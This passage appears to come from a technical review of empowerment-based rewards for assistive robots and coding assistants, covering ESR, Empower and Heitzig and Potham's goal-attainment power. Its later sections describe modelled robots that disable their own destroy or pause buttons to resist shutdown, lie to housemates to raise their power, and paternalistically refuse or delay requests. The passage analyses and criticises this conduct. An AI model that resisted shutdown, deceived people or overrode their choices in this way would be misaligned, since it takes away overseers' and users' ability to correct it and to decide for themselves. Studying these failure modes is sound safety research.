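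An assistive robot could face the same choice. A wheelchair that stops at the top of a flight of stairs, whatever the joystick input, takes away the person's influence at that moment but preserves it for the rest of the day. A reward that counts only the next second would penalise stopping, while one that counts only the end of the day could leave a great deal of overriding unpenalised. Reddy and colleagues chose the longer interval after seeing the first result, and they acknowledge that a designer has to know in advance how soon a person wants their commands to take effect.

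They also tested the method on Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 games the lander usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed, but the only player was the first author.

### Asking whether the robot succeeded

A robot can also learn to follow a person's commands without a reward for control. In *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), 12 people used their eyes and an ordinary webcam to steer a simulated robot arm as it flipped light switches, opened a shelf door to reach a bottle, and turned a valve. The reward came from the person, who pressed a button after each attempt to indicate whether the robot had done what they wanted.

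The robot had already practised such tasks without a person, so it only had to learn what each person's gaze meant. When someone succeeded after several failures, the software treated the failures as attempts at the same goal and worked out what the robot should have done each time. It learned in under ten minutes, and most people succeeded more often than with an interface that did not adapt.

This reward encourages the robot to obey the person. If a person is equally likely to want any of three switches, a robot that always flips the same one earns the reward a third of the time. To do better, it has to use the person's gaze to choose the switch. But the button records only whether the task succeeded, so the reward doesn't encourage the robot to let the person choose how it moves. The person also has to judge every attempt during training, which Du's and Reddy's methods don't require.

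### Robots that move among people

Navigation research has applied empowerment to pedestrians, who usually have no controls to operate. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewarded a simulated robot for keeping nearby people's empowerment high, so that it would disturb them as little as possible.

Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, used pedestrians' empowerment to score robots rather than to train them. Simulated people and a robot started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. People's empowerment fell as everyone met in the middle, recovered as they moved apart, and was lower in larger crowds. It also differed significantly between steering methods for the robot. The score therefore changes in sensible ways, but the simulated people all followed the same collision-avoidance program and couldn't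 report whether a higher score felt like more freedom. In a crowd, much of the loss also comes from other pedestrians rather than the robot.

Studies with physical robots and the people who would use them tend to measure independence more directly. *Navigation beyond Wayfinding* (2026) tested a guide robot for visually impaired people on tasks such as getting through doors. The researchers measured independence by counting how often an experimenter had to step in because a user had been stuck for more than five seconds. These interventions are easy to count and matter to users, but a robot that led someone smoothly to the wrong place would also get a perfect score. To find out whether a reward for control helps the users of such a robot, researchers would also have to let them change their minds on the way and see whether the robot changes course.

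## Can a robot learn to widen a person's options without a simulator?

The Lunar Lander copilot could look ahead because the game's program calculates the effect of every command. No program does that for someone's kitchen, so several groups have tried to estimate a person's options from records of what people and helpers do. Helpers trained this way have opened doors, passed ingredients and held off pursuers, but their partners in these tests were software. The only test with real people used a coding assistant rather than a robot.

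### Why simulating futures breaks down

A person on a grid who can step in four directions or stay still has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible action sequences over ten steps. Du and colleagues estimated empowerment from 1,000 random paths, which worked because a person boxed in by blocks has few places to go. In a larger grid, only one sequence might lead to a garden within ten steps, and 1,000 random paths would have about a 0.01% chance of including it. If they all missed it, the garden would add nothing to the person's measured options, and a robot could block the way there without losing any reward.

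Simulating more paths takes more computation, and every path needs a model of how the world responds to each action. A robot could learn that model from experience, but *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that this also fails when the world is hard to model.

### Learning another agent's choices by watching

Franzmeyer and colleagues train a helper to increase the choice of another agent, which they call the leader. In small worlds, the helper can estimate this choice by counting where the leader goes. Suppose a door stays open while a robot stands on a switch. In 20 observations with the robot on the switch, a person in the hall went to the kitchen 10 times and the garden 10 times. In 20 observations with the robot elsewhere, the person stayed in the hall. From these frequencies, the person's entropic choice is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second, so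 the robot gets a higher reward for standing on the switch, even though it doesn't know where the person wants to go. To estimate choice several steps ahead, the program applies the frequencies repeatedly, assuming that the helper stays where it is.

The state includes the helper's position as well as the leader's, so a helper could raise the entropy of the state just by wandering about. To prevent this, the measure subtracts the helper's own contribution:

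H(state | helper's actions) = H(state, helper's actions) − H(helper's actions)

Suppose the person is equally likely to go to the kitchen or the garden, and the robot moves at random to one of four spots. Together they have eight equally likely arrangements, or 3 bits. Subtracting the 2 bits that come from the robot's actions leaves 1 bit for the person's choice. Without the subtraction, the robot would earn 2 bits for wandering and only 1 for opening the door.

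### Doors, dead ends and apples

In the first test, a door separated a software leader from an apple, and the helper could hold the door open by standing on a switch. The helper looked 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7. It opened the door when it looked far ahead and the discount factor was high, but did nothing useful when both values were low.

In another test, the door was always open and the apple was in a dead end, so the helper only had to stay out of the way. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it blocked the entrance instead. From a dead end, the leader can reach few places in the next step or two, so the helper got more reward by keeping the leader out, even though the leader wanted to go in. An assistive robot could make the same mistake at a bathroom, since many bathrooms are dead ends. A longer horizon removed the problem in this grid.

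The method of Du and colleagues was even more sensitive to the horizon. When Franzmeyer and colleagues tried it with horizons from 1 to 12 steps, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 steps and kept the dead end clear only at 1 or 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's measure mixes the helper's options with the leader's.

For larger worlds, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game, two agents can eat an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. While the leader waits beside an apple for its partner, its only sensible action is to stay put. After they eat it, the leader can head for any other apple. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55.3% of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19.1% with a partner that moved at random. A helper rewarded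 for this choice learned to forage with the leader, which then collected about as many apples as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward.

In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were rewarded for how much choice the leader had than when they shared its penalty for being caught. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, while the penalty arrives only after it has been caught. Rewarding choice also worked in a task without movement, in which a helper distributed three kinds of supplies to two consumers who each used only two kinds. About 34% of the consumers' attempts to consume supplies failed when the helper distributed them at random, compared with 7–8% when it maximised their choice and 8% when it knew their preferences.

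These results are less informative about learning from observation. In the foraging and tag games, the program calculated choice directly from the leader's policy, which it could read because the leader was software. A robot would have to estimate a person's policy from their behaviour.

Immediate choice can also fall when a person's situation improves. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational leader with β = 1 chooses between two apples, each worth 1. The leader picks each apple half the time, which gives 1 bit of immediate choice. If the helper makes one apple worth 3, the leader picks that one 88% of the time, and immediate choice falls to 0.53 bits. A helper rewarded for immediate choice would therefore get more reward by leaving the apples equal.

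### Matching actions to their futures

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduces a method called ESR, short for empowerment via successor representations, which estimates effective empowerment in worlds too large for counting. Neural networks turn each situation into a list of numbers, called a *representation*. ESR learns three of them:

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the state together with the robot's action and the person's action.
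- φ′(s, aᴿ) leaves out the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a state at a random later time.

Training works like a matching exercise. The program takes N recorded moments and the state that followed each one some time later. It then adjusts the networks so that each moment matches its own later state better than it matches the other N − 1. The score for a match is the *inner product*, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If x₁ to x_N represent the moments and y₁ to y_N the later states, training maximises

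Σᵢ log( exp(xᵢ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ) )

plus the same sum with the roles of x and y swapped. Researchers call this a *contrastive* loss, because the networks learn by contrasting the true pairs with false ones. The program does this once with φ and once with φ′. With enough training, the scores settle at

φ · ψ(g) = log( P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g) ) + a constant

φ′ · ψ(g) = log( P(g | s, aᴿ) / P(g) ) + another constant

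where g is a later state and P(g) is how common it is overall. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels P(g) and leaves the logarithm of how much likelier g became because of what the person did.

Suppose a wheelchair user is in the garden 10% of the time overall. They are now in the hall, from which they go to the garden half the time, and they steer towards the garden door. In bits, and ignoring the constants, the first score is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 and the second is log₂(0.5/0.1) = 2.32, a difference of 1 bit. If the robot were going to push the chair into the garden whatever the person did, both scores would be 3.32 and the difference would be 0.

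The average of this difference over the person's actions and what follows them is the mutual information in the definition of effective empowerment. The unknown constants shift every reward equally, so they don't affect which policy is best. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to maximize the long-run total reward. A version that considered only the immediate reward did far worse.

ESR therefore calculates its reward without simulating futures, but the robot still learns by trial and error alongside the person and needs new data as its behaviour changes. In the experiments, both the robot and the person were software, so mistakes harmed no one. A wheelchair user would have to put up with the robot's mistakes, such as opening the wrong door, while it learned.

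### A grid of blocks and a game kitchen

The first experiment used Du and colleagues' grid, where a helper moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than their method but reached a similar reward. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better, while their method did worse than a helper that acted at random.

The second used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate recorded human play took the person's role, and the helper moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

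| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Compared with a helper pressing buttons at random, ESR scored 32% more in Cramped Room, 21% more in Asymmetric Advantages and 40% more in Coordination Ring, where every score was low. In Cramped Room, ESR also scored more than twice as much as reward inference and about 18 times as much as the older method, but these are weak comparisons because both methods scored less than the random helper.

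In Coordination Ring, the helper learned to wait until the simulated person put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. Someone who wanted a helper to follow their lead would want this. But the simulated person was a program imitating people, and unlike real people, it couldn't get annoyed, change its plans or work out what the helper was doing. The study didn't test the helper with real people.

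### Does more influence mean more reward?

Influence matters to most people because it helps them get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a theorem connecting the two. Rearranged, it is

J ≥ (e/β) · √E

where E is effective empowerment, measured with natural logarithms, β is the person's consistency and e is 2.718. J is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 5 and E is 0.5, J is at least 0.38. Raising E raises this floor, even though the robot knows nothing about the goal.

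The theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over every possible state. The room with four doors has 48 states, most of which differ only in which doors are open. For the theorem to apply, the person would have to be as likely to care about having door A open and door B shut as about being in the garden. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows that if some states matter more than others, actions can carry an unlimited amount of information about the future while bringing almost no reward.

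The theorem also assumes that the person could reach every state, given enough time. A broken hip or a smashed heirloom violates that assumption, and these are the losses a robot most needs to avoid.

Finally, the theorem requires a discount factor "sufficiently" close to 1 but gives no threshold. The grid tests used 0.9. As the discount factor approaches 1, "later" moves so far into the future that one push on a joystick no longer affects where the chair will be. The push still helps predict the chair's position, but only because both reflect what the person wants. Someone who steers to the garden today will probably be in the garden at some point next month, though not because of today's push. In that limit, effective empowerment measures how well actions reveal a person's goals more than how much they change the world.

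Even if all the assumptions hold, a minimum average success rate doesn't guarantee that the robot will help a particular person. Suppose there are four equally likely goals. One robot lets people reach each goal half the time, for an average of 0.5. Another lets them reach three goals every time and the fourth never, for an average of 0.75. The second robot is better on average but useless to anyone with the fourth goal. Users therefore need to know what the robot does for their own goals.

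One step in the proof is also weak. It uses the square of the person's average reward to set an upper limit on how much information an action carries about the goal. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals, each achieved by a different action, with success worth 1 and β equal to 1. The person then picks the right action 2.7% of the time, and their choice carries about 0.0097 units of information about the goal, which is above the proof's limit of about 0.0001.

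Ji and colleagues offer firmer support for the general idea. They consider an agent that learns a set of skills before finding out what the reward is. If the world has a finite number of states and rewards vary equally in all of them, the average reward from the best skill is at least about half the information that the choice of skill carries about the future. But this is also only a lower bound, so it can't be used to rank situations. In one example, two reliable options carry more information than three less reliable ones, yet the three bring more reward on average.

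The result fails in continuous worlds, where most robots work. Suppose a wheelchair can stop at any of 1,000 spots within a centimetre, and its sensors can distinguish them. Choosing a spot carries about 10 bits of information, while choosing between the kitchen and the garden carries 1. Ji and colleagues prove that the information can grow without limit while the difference in reward shrinks to almost nothing.

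A person's influence may also work against them, as with the joystick wired backwards. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that rewiring an interface can put every goal out of reach without changing how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal. They point out that any other measure unaffected by such rewiring also fails to detect this harm.

### What people do and what they could do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also describes effective empowerment as the size of the set of futures a person can reach. It equates the mutual information with the largest *divergence*, a measure of how much the future after one action differs from the person's average future, but in general the mutual information is the average of these divergences over the person's actions.

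Suppose someone goes to the garden 90% of the time and the kitchen 10%. Steering to the garden has a divergence of log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, and steering to the kitchen has a divergence of log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. The person's effective empowerment is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. The largest divergence is about seven times that. The average and the largest are equal if the person goes to each place half the time, because both divergences are then 1 bit. Ji and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ESR, prove the corrected version, in which the largest divergence equals the maximum possible information. The size of the reachable set is therefore a good description of empowerment, but ESR rewards a different quantity when a person favors some options over others.

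Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate the maximum itself, using only stored records. They warn that estimates based on current behaviour can fall far below it. Their program trains a fixed number of skills so that the skill in use can be identified from later states. The records only have to show what individual actions led to, because the program can chain these steps together to predict where a skill would lead, even if nobody has ever followed it from start to finish. A penalty keeps each skill close to actions that appear in the records.

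For an assistive robot, this could mean counting a rarely used kitchen door as one of a person's options, without putting that person through hours of trial and error. However, Garg and colleagues used their estimate to help software explore simulated worlds, not to assist people. A robot would also learn little from records made before it arrived about what the person could do with its help.

### Teaching an assistant when to stop

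Programmers who use AI assistants have a similar problem to people whose robot takes over too early. The assistant suggests a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it and then has to find and fix the part based on a wrong guess. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

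Their method, Empower, starts with finished programs and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that follows, piece by piece. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation) < η

In other words, the whole continuation must have a probability above 2^(−η). Suppose the next six pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The combined probability is 85% after three pieces, 51% after four, 15% after five and 5% after six. With η = 0.32, the cut-off is 80%, so the assistant learns to stop after three pieces. With η = 4, the cut-off is about 6%, so it learns to stop after five.

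The rule is connected to effective empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy. If the next line of code is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well write it. But some choices that are hard to predict also have little influence, such as a variable's name, which seldom matters. An assistant following the rule would still stop and leave the name to the programmer.

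Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with language models playing the programmer. With one simulated programmer, a small assistant trained this way helped solve 17.6% of 554 problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative, which had learned to write continuations of a fixed length. With another, the same assistant reached 28.2%, against 17.0%. One of the other assistants improved only from 19.8% to 21.8%, which is within the margin of error. They report no result for the simulated programmers working alone, so we can compare the assistants but can't tell how much any of them helped.

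Eighteen people then worked on a Python problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One used Empower, and the other was an untrained version that ended each suggestion after 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they later deleted less of the text they had accepted from Empower. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long.

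The study is good evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It is weaker evidence for the underlying theory, because people might have been just as happy with a simpler method that made fewer, shorter suggestions. Participants still rejected more than 90% of suggestions, and the survey didn't measure how much control they felt they had. The simulations also used η = 0.32, while the researchers chose η = 4 for the study after a pilot with real users.

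### From suggestions to movements

A feeding robot could follow the same rule. Once someone has chosen a piece of melon, the robot can predict that they want it on the fork and near their mouth, so it carries out those movements and stops. If they choose melon, grapes or bread about equally often, it waits for them to pick the next bite. The robot wouldn't need a list of the person's long-term goals to do this. In the feeding studies, the participants who most wanted to delegate preferred a similar division of work.

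However, a robot has less room for error than a coding assistant, because a programmer can ignore suggested code, but a robot's arm has already moved by the time a person objects. The rule also requires the robot to predict well what the person will do next. Language models learn to predict code from vast amounts of data, while a home robot might have only a few weeks of data on one person's meals.

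The choice of η would also matter more. If each small movement is 95% predictable, a robot with the cut-off from the simulations would make four movements before stopping. With the cut-off from the human study, it would make 54, which could cover most of a meal.

The rule also treats a predictable decision as an unimportant one. Someone who makes tea at four every afternoon is predictable, so the robot would learn to make it for them. They may be glad of the help, or making the tea may be the part of the day they most want to keep for themselves. The records of their habit look the same either way, so the robot would have to ask.

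## When does keeping options open work against the person?

A robot rewarded for keeping a person's options open loses reward when the person uses one up, even if that is exactly what they want. The same reward can lead the robot to shorten a menu, question an order, withhold a knife or disable its own off switch. Its actions in these cases depend on its predictions about the person, and it can easily mistake a disability for poor judgement.

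Heitzig and Potham have examined several of these cases using goal-attainment power, which measures how many goals a person can reach and how reliably. Their results on menus, confirmation and off switches are mathematical and come from models with one person and a few states. Their claims about harm and false beliefs are conjecture.

### Commitments that close off other choices

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to raise a simulated person's power in a small grid with a locked door. The robot didn't know the person's goal, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The person could go to one square in this grid and still go to another later, so unlocking the door had no drawback.

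Many things people want close off other options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, and describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. In an online discussion of the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Zhao adds the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree.

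One reply is that having a child is itself an option, so a robot that prevented it would reduce the family's power. This reply is only partly right, as a smaller commitment shows. Suppose a wheelchair user can spend each evening in any of eight places, and owning a dog would rule out four of them. The robot's list contains nine goals: the eight places and having a dog. The person is certain to attain any goal open to them.

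- If the robot prevents the adoption, the person can attain eight goals and has 3 bits of power.
- If they are free to adopt but haven't yet, they can attain nine goals and have 3.17 bits.
- Once they have the dog, they can attain five goals, counting the dog itself, and have 2.32 bits.

Allowing the adoption therefore adds 0.17 bits for each day the person has no dog and subtracts 0.68 bits for each day they have one. A robot that adds up the bits will allow the adoption only if it predicts at least four days without a dog for every day with one, so the person keeps the option only if the robot thinks they are unlikely to take it.

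Heitzig and Potham's robot would be stricter. For a single person, with the relevant parameters set to 1, it penalizes each step by 2^(−power) and tries to keep the discounted total small. Periods of low power then count for more, and the person would have to spend at least 5.4 days without a dog for every day with one.

A better reply is that commitments also open up options. If the list includes four things people can do only with their own dog, such as training it or entering it in a show, the owner can attain nine goals instead of five. Preventing the adoption would leave them with eight, so the robot no longer has a reason to prevent it. But this works only if whoever wrote the list thought of those goals.

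*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that power is useful for nearly all final goals, which suggests that a robot with a long enough horizon would rarely work against the person. A longer horizon might have helped the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of landing, because a lander with limited fuel can't stay up forever. But people save money to spend it, and Zhao points out that a robot with too long a horizon would never let them spend it. A robot with too short a horizon would ignore their future, and Zhao doubts that it's easy to choose a cut-off between the two.

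### Too many options

In the earlier example of a feeding robot's menu, the person had less power with twenty dishes than with six, because a longer menu led to more mistakes. With k dishes, they pick the one they want with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and their power is log₂(k · C^ζ). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, two dishes give 0.63 bits, slightly less than twenty do, so a menu can also be too short.

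Adding a dish raises k but lowers C. Power is highest where the two effects balance, which is where its derivative with respect to k is zero:

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), so k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Here the best menu size is about 6.4 dishes, and the best whole number is six. With β = 1 the best menu has two dishes, and with β = 3 it has nineteen. A robot that treats every wrong button press as a poor choice would estimate a low β for someone with a tremor and offer them very few dishes.

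The formula also doesn't show that someone with twenty dishes in the kitchen is better off hearing about six. Suppose they are equally likely to want any of the twenty. If the robot offers them all, they get the one they want 28% of the time. If it offers six, they get it only 18% of the time, because the dish is on the menu 30% of the time and they pick it correctly in 60% of those cases. The short menu still scores higher because ζ = 2 favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones. As ζ gets closer to 1, the highest-scoring menu grows without limit.

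The robot could instead ask two questions, first offering four kinds of food and then five dishes of the chosen kind. If β is 2 for both questions, the person gets the right dish 46% of the time. Their power is 2.09 bits, nearly twice that of the best single menu, and the robot hasn't left out any dishes. But the person has to answer an extra question at every meal, which matters if they find each answer tiring.

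### Asking again before acting

A robot can also protect people from their own slips by asking them to confirm an order. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person wants one of two things and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot commits in advance to acting once the person has given the same answer k times in a row, counting the original order. If the answers disagree, they start again. The best k maximises

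γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

where γ is the person's discount factor. The top line is the discounted chance that all k answers are right, and the inner bracket on the bottom is the chance that they disagree. The table shows what happens with an error rate of 10% and γ = 0.99.

| Matching answers required | Robot ends up doing the wrong thing | Average number of answers | Discounted chance of the right result |
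|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The best k is 2, so the robot asks for confirmation once. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper gives the number of confirmations as two, which the later paper corrects. If the person needs things done quickly, so that γ is 0.9, the best k is 1 and the robot obeys at once.

The proof assumes that the robot considers only the power the person has at the start. A robot that also valued the person's later power would have a second reason to ask for confirmation, because an irreversible choice stays open until the robot acts on it. Confirmation then starts to look like paternalism, because the delay would raise the robot's reward even if the person had made no mistake. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot will eventually obey, because a goal the robot never carried out would add nothing to the person's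 power.

Confirmation is easier to defend if the robot fixes the number of questions in advance and asks that many for every order of the same kind, as it does in the model. A robot that asked once about going to the garden and three times about a second dessert would be pressuring the person. Heitzig and Potham also prove that when one perfectly rational person can't be sure what the robot will do, the robot does at least as well by committing to its best plan. Giving up some of its own options can increase the person's, because the person can then plan around what the robot will do.

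Even a fixed rule burdens some people more than others. For someone with a 30% error rate, the best k is 3, and the person has to give about eight answers on average before the robot acts. As with repeated presses of an off switch, asking again does little to correct errors that consistently go in the same direction, so moving the confirmation button or accepting a spoken yes would help more.

### Dangerous objects

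Suppose someone asks the robot for a sharp kitchen knife. Having it would raise their power from 2 bits to 3 for a day, but a serious injury would cut their power from 2 bits to 0 for thirty days. A robot that adds up the bits over those days will hand over the knife if it estimates the chance of injury to be below 1 in 60. Heitzig and Potham expect, but haven't proved, that their robot will make this kind of trade-off and provide dangerous means only if the person will most probably not harm themselves.

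Loss of power is an incomplete measure of harm. It leaves out a burn that hurts for a week but doesn't stop the person from doing anything, and the loss of a pleasure that leads to no further goals. The robot might therefore do too little to prevent pain and too much to stop people from taking risks they enjoy.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper adds that the robot must also believe the person is sufficiently rational. This could again count against someone whose hands are unsteady but whose judgement is sound. They may be right to want the knife even though they are more likely to cut themselves. A robot could hold the food steady or offer a safer knife instead of refusing on the basis of a single probability.

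Zhao considers a person who wants to die the clearest case of conflict between empowerment and what someone wants. In a crisis, a robot is right to refuse to help the person die and to call for support. But a reward for future power would also count against helping a patient who has decided, after long thought and with their doctors, to stop life-prolonging treatment. The reward treats the two cases alike because both end with the person having no power, and it cannot account for how they reached the decision.

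### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also model a robot that can enable or disable two buttons. One pauses the robot until the person restarts it, and the other destroys it. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because it gives them another option. But the robot can't help the person while it is paused or after it is destroyed.

They conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. It disables the pause button too if it expects the person to use the buttons too often, or if the person would lose too much power without its help. In one example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the pause button working only if it expects to be paused less than about one step in eleven.

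The proof is more reassuring than it should be, because it doesn't use the reward that the paper defines. With the parameters at 1, the definition gives a step with y bits of power a penalty of 2^(−y), but the proof uses 1/y. With the defined penalty and γ close to 1, the robot leaves the pause button on only if it expects to be paused for less than

1 / (2^d − 1)

of the time, where d is the number of bits its help is worth. This is a third of the time if d is 2, a seventh if d is 3, and about a thousandth if d is 10, as in the example. Smaller parameters bring the limit closer to the published one. The robot still objects to being destroyed more than to being paused. If d is 2, γ is 0.99 and the person never uses the pause button, it leaves the destroy button on only if it expects them to press it less than about once in 1,400 steps.

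People who need the robot most would therefore have the least say over when it stops. Someone who manages nearly everything alone could pause it often, but the button might no longer work for someone who relies on the robot to eat, dress and move around. As in the dog example, the robot leaves the option open only to people who rarely use it.

The robot also can't infer from a press of the off button that its help is unwelcome. In the off-switch game, the person's decision to stop the robot was evidence that its action was bad. Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about what the person wants, and it estimates the value of its help from its model of the world. If that model is wrong and the robot is in the way, it might disable the button that the person needs to stop it.

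Heitzig and Potham respond that the robot resists being switched off only when resisting increases human power as they measure it, so the behaviour isn't clearly undesirable. But they say that their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. One of these is surely the ability to refuse help without first convincing the helper, which is another reason to fit a switch that the robot can't disable.

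### False beliefs that raise power

A robot could also deceive people in order to increase what they can achieve. Heitzig and Potham suggest this might happen when people don't trust each other but would cooperate if they did. Suppose two housemates want to cook a meal that takes two people. Each will turn up 90% of the time if they think the other is coming, and 20% of the time otherwise. If the robot falsely tells each that the other has already agreed, the chance that both turn up rises from 4% to 81%.

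Both housemates may be pleased with the result, but the robot has made their decision for them by controlling what they believed. The reward does nothing to discourage this. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between people's beliefs about each other and the robot's predictions, which would also give the robot a reason to share those predictions. In the example, though, the lie becomes partly true because it makes each housemate likely to come. The designer would have to decide whether to compare beliefs with what people would have done if the robot had not spoken or with what they do afterwards. The penalty would also not stop the robot from misleading someone about their own abilities, because it covers only beliefs about other people.

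A robot rewarded for ratings can gain by changing what a person likes. This is less of a problem with goal-attainment power, which counts every listed goal equally, whatever the person wants at the moment, so changing their tastes would not in itself increase the reward. Effective empowerment lacks this protection, because a robot could raise it by disrupting the routine of someone who goes to the garden every day.

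### Help that weakens skills

A person may also lose options over time because they stop practising what the robot does for them. The best evidence for this comes from people using a chatbot. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group get answers from an AI assistant. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. The people who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and skipped more of them.

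This comparison was not quite fair because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. That removed weak students from the group without help, but not weak students who had got their answers from the assistant. The researchers fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the assistance began. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant.

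How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had no assistant. People chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and forgetting how to subtract fractions differs from losing the strength or habit of dressing oneself.

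Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward to prevent this kind of dependence. They call it the *value of independence*:

E[Σ γᵏ · (task reward at step k, with no help from now on)]

The coach therefore gets more reward the better the person would do if it left at that moment. Calculating that performance during training takes a lot of computation, so the researchers rewarded increases in skill instead. They prove that, if more skilled people perform better alone, a coach that is at least as likely as another to raise skill at every level also does at least as well on average on the value of independence.

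An automated coach was trained with simulated learners and then tested with 33 people flying a racing drone in a simulator. The coach mixed its commands with the person's, giving beginners more help and varying the amount around the gates. After about 40 minutes of training, people flew without it, and their lap times had fallen by 27.9% on average. Lap times fell by 11.3% with a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and by 6.2% with a copilot that intervened as little as possible. Failures per lap fell by 3.5 with the first coach, 2.0 with the fixed-schedule coach and 1.1 with the copilot.

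Only users of Wang and colleagues' coach improved significantly on both measures, but the differences between the three groups of 11 were not statistically significant (p-values of 0.09 to 0.16). No group practised without a coach, so we can't tell whether any of the three coaches was better than practising alone. The test also came straight after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the skill lasts.

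A robot coach that is rewarded for increasing a person's skill suits someone recovering from a stroke better than someone with a permanent spinal injury. If a person cannot regain a skill, this reward gives the robot no reason to help them with the task at all. Letting people fail is also safer in a drone simulator than in a kitchen with hot tea. A home robot would have to ask the person which skills they want to keep or regain.

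As a more general precaution, Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot plan as if it might break down. Suppose a person has 3 bits of power while the robot dresses them, but would have only 1 bit if it broke down, because they would be out of practice. If the robot teaches them to dress themselves instead, they have 2 bits whether it works or not. With a penalty of 2^(−power) per step, teaching is better if the robot assumes it will be broken for more than a third of the time that counts in its planning.

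No one would buy a robot that unreliable, so the designer has to exaggerate the risk of failure. Heitzig and Potham suggest a chance of failure per step greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the robot's discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and failure is permanent, the robot is out of action for about half of its discounted future, which is enough to make it teach the person. But the same assumption could lead it to push lessons on someone who is tired and just wants to get dressed.

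They also suggest having the robot plan for the possibility that it becomes corrupted and starts to reduce people's power. This would give it a reason to leave the destroy button working, and their calculation for the two buttons doesn't include that reason. Teaching would also help protect the pause button, because the more a person can do without the robot, the less power they lose when they pause it.

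## What happens to other people who share the space?

A robot that gives its user more control can leave other people in the space with less. Suppose it clears a wheelchair user's bedroom door by pushing a trolley into the corridor. The user can now get out, but a housemate has trouble getting past the trolley. The housemate is a *bystander*, someone the robot affects but is not trying to help. If the reward counts only the user's options, the robot has no reason to put the trolley somewhere else.

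### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, define bystander disempowerment by comparing the robot with a reference policy:

loss = J(reference policy) − J(robot's policy)

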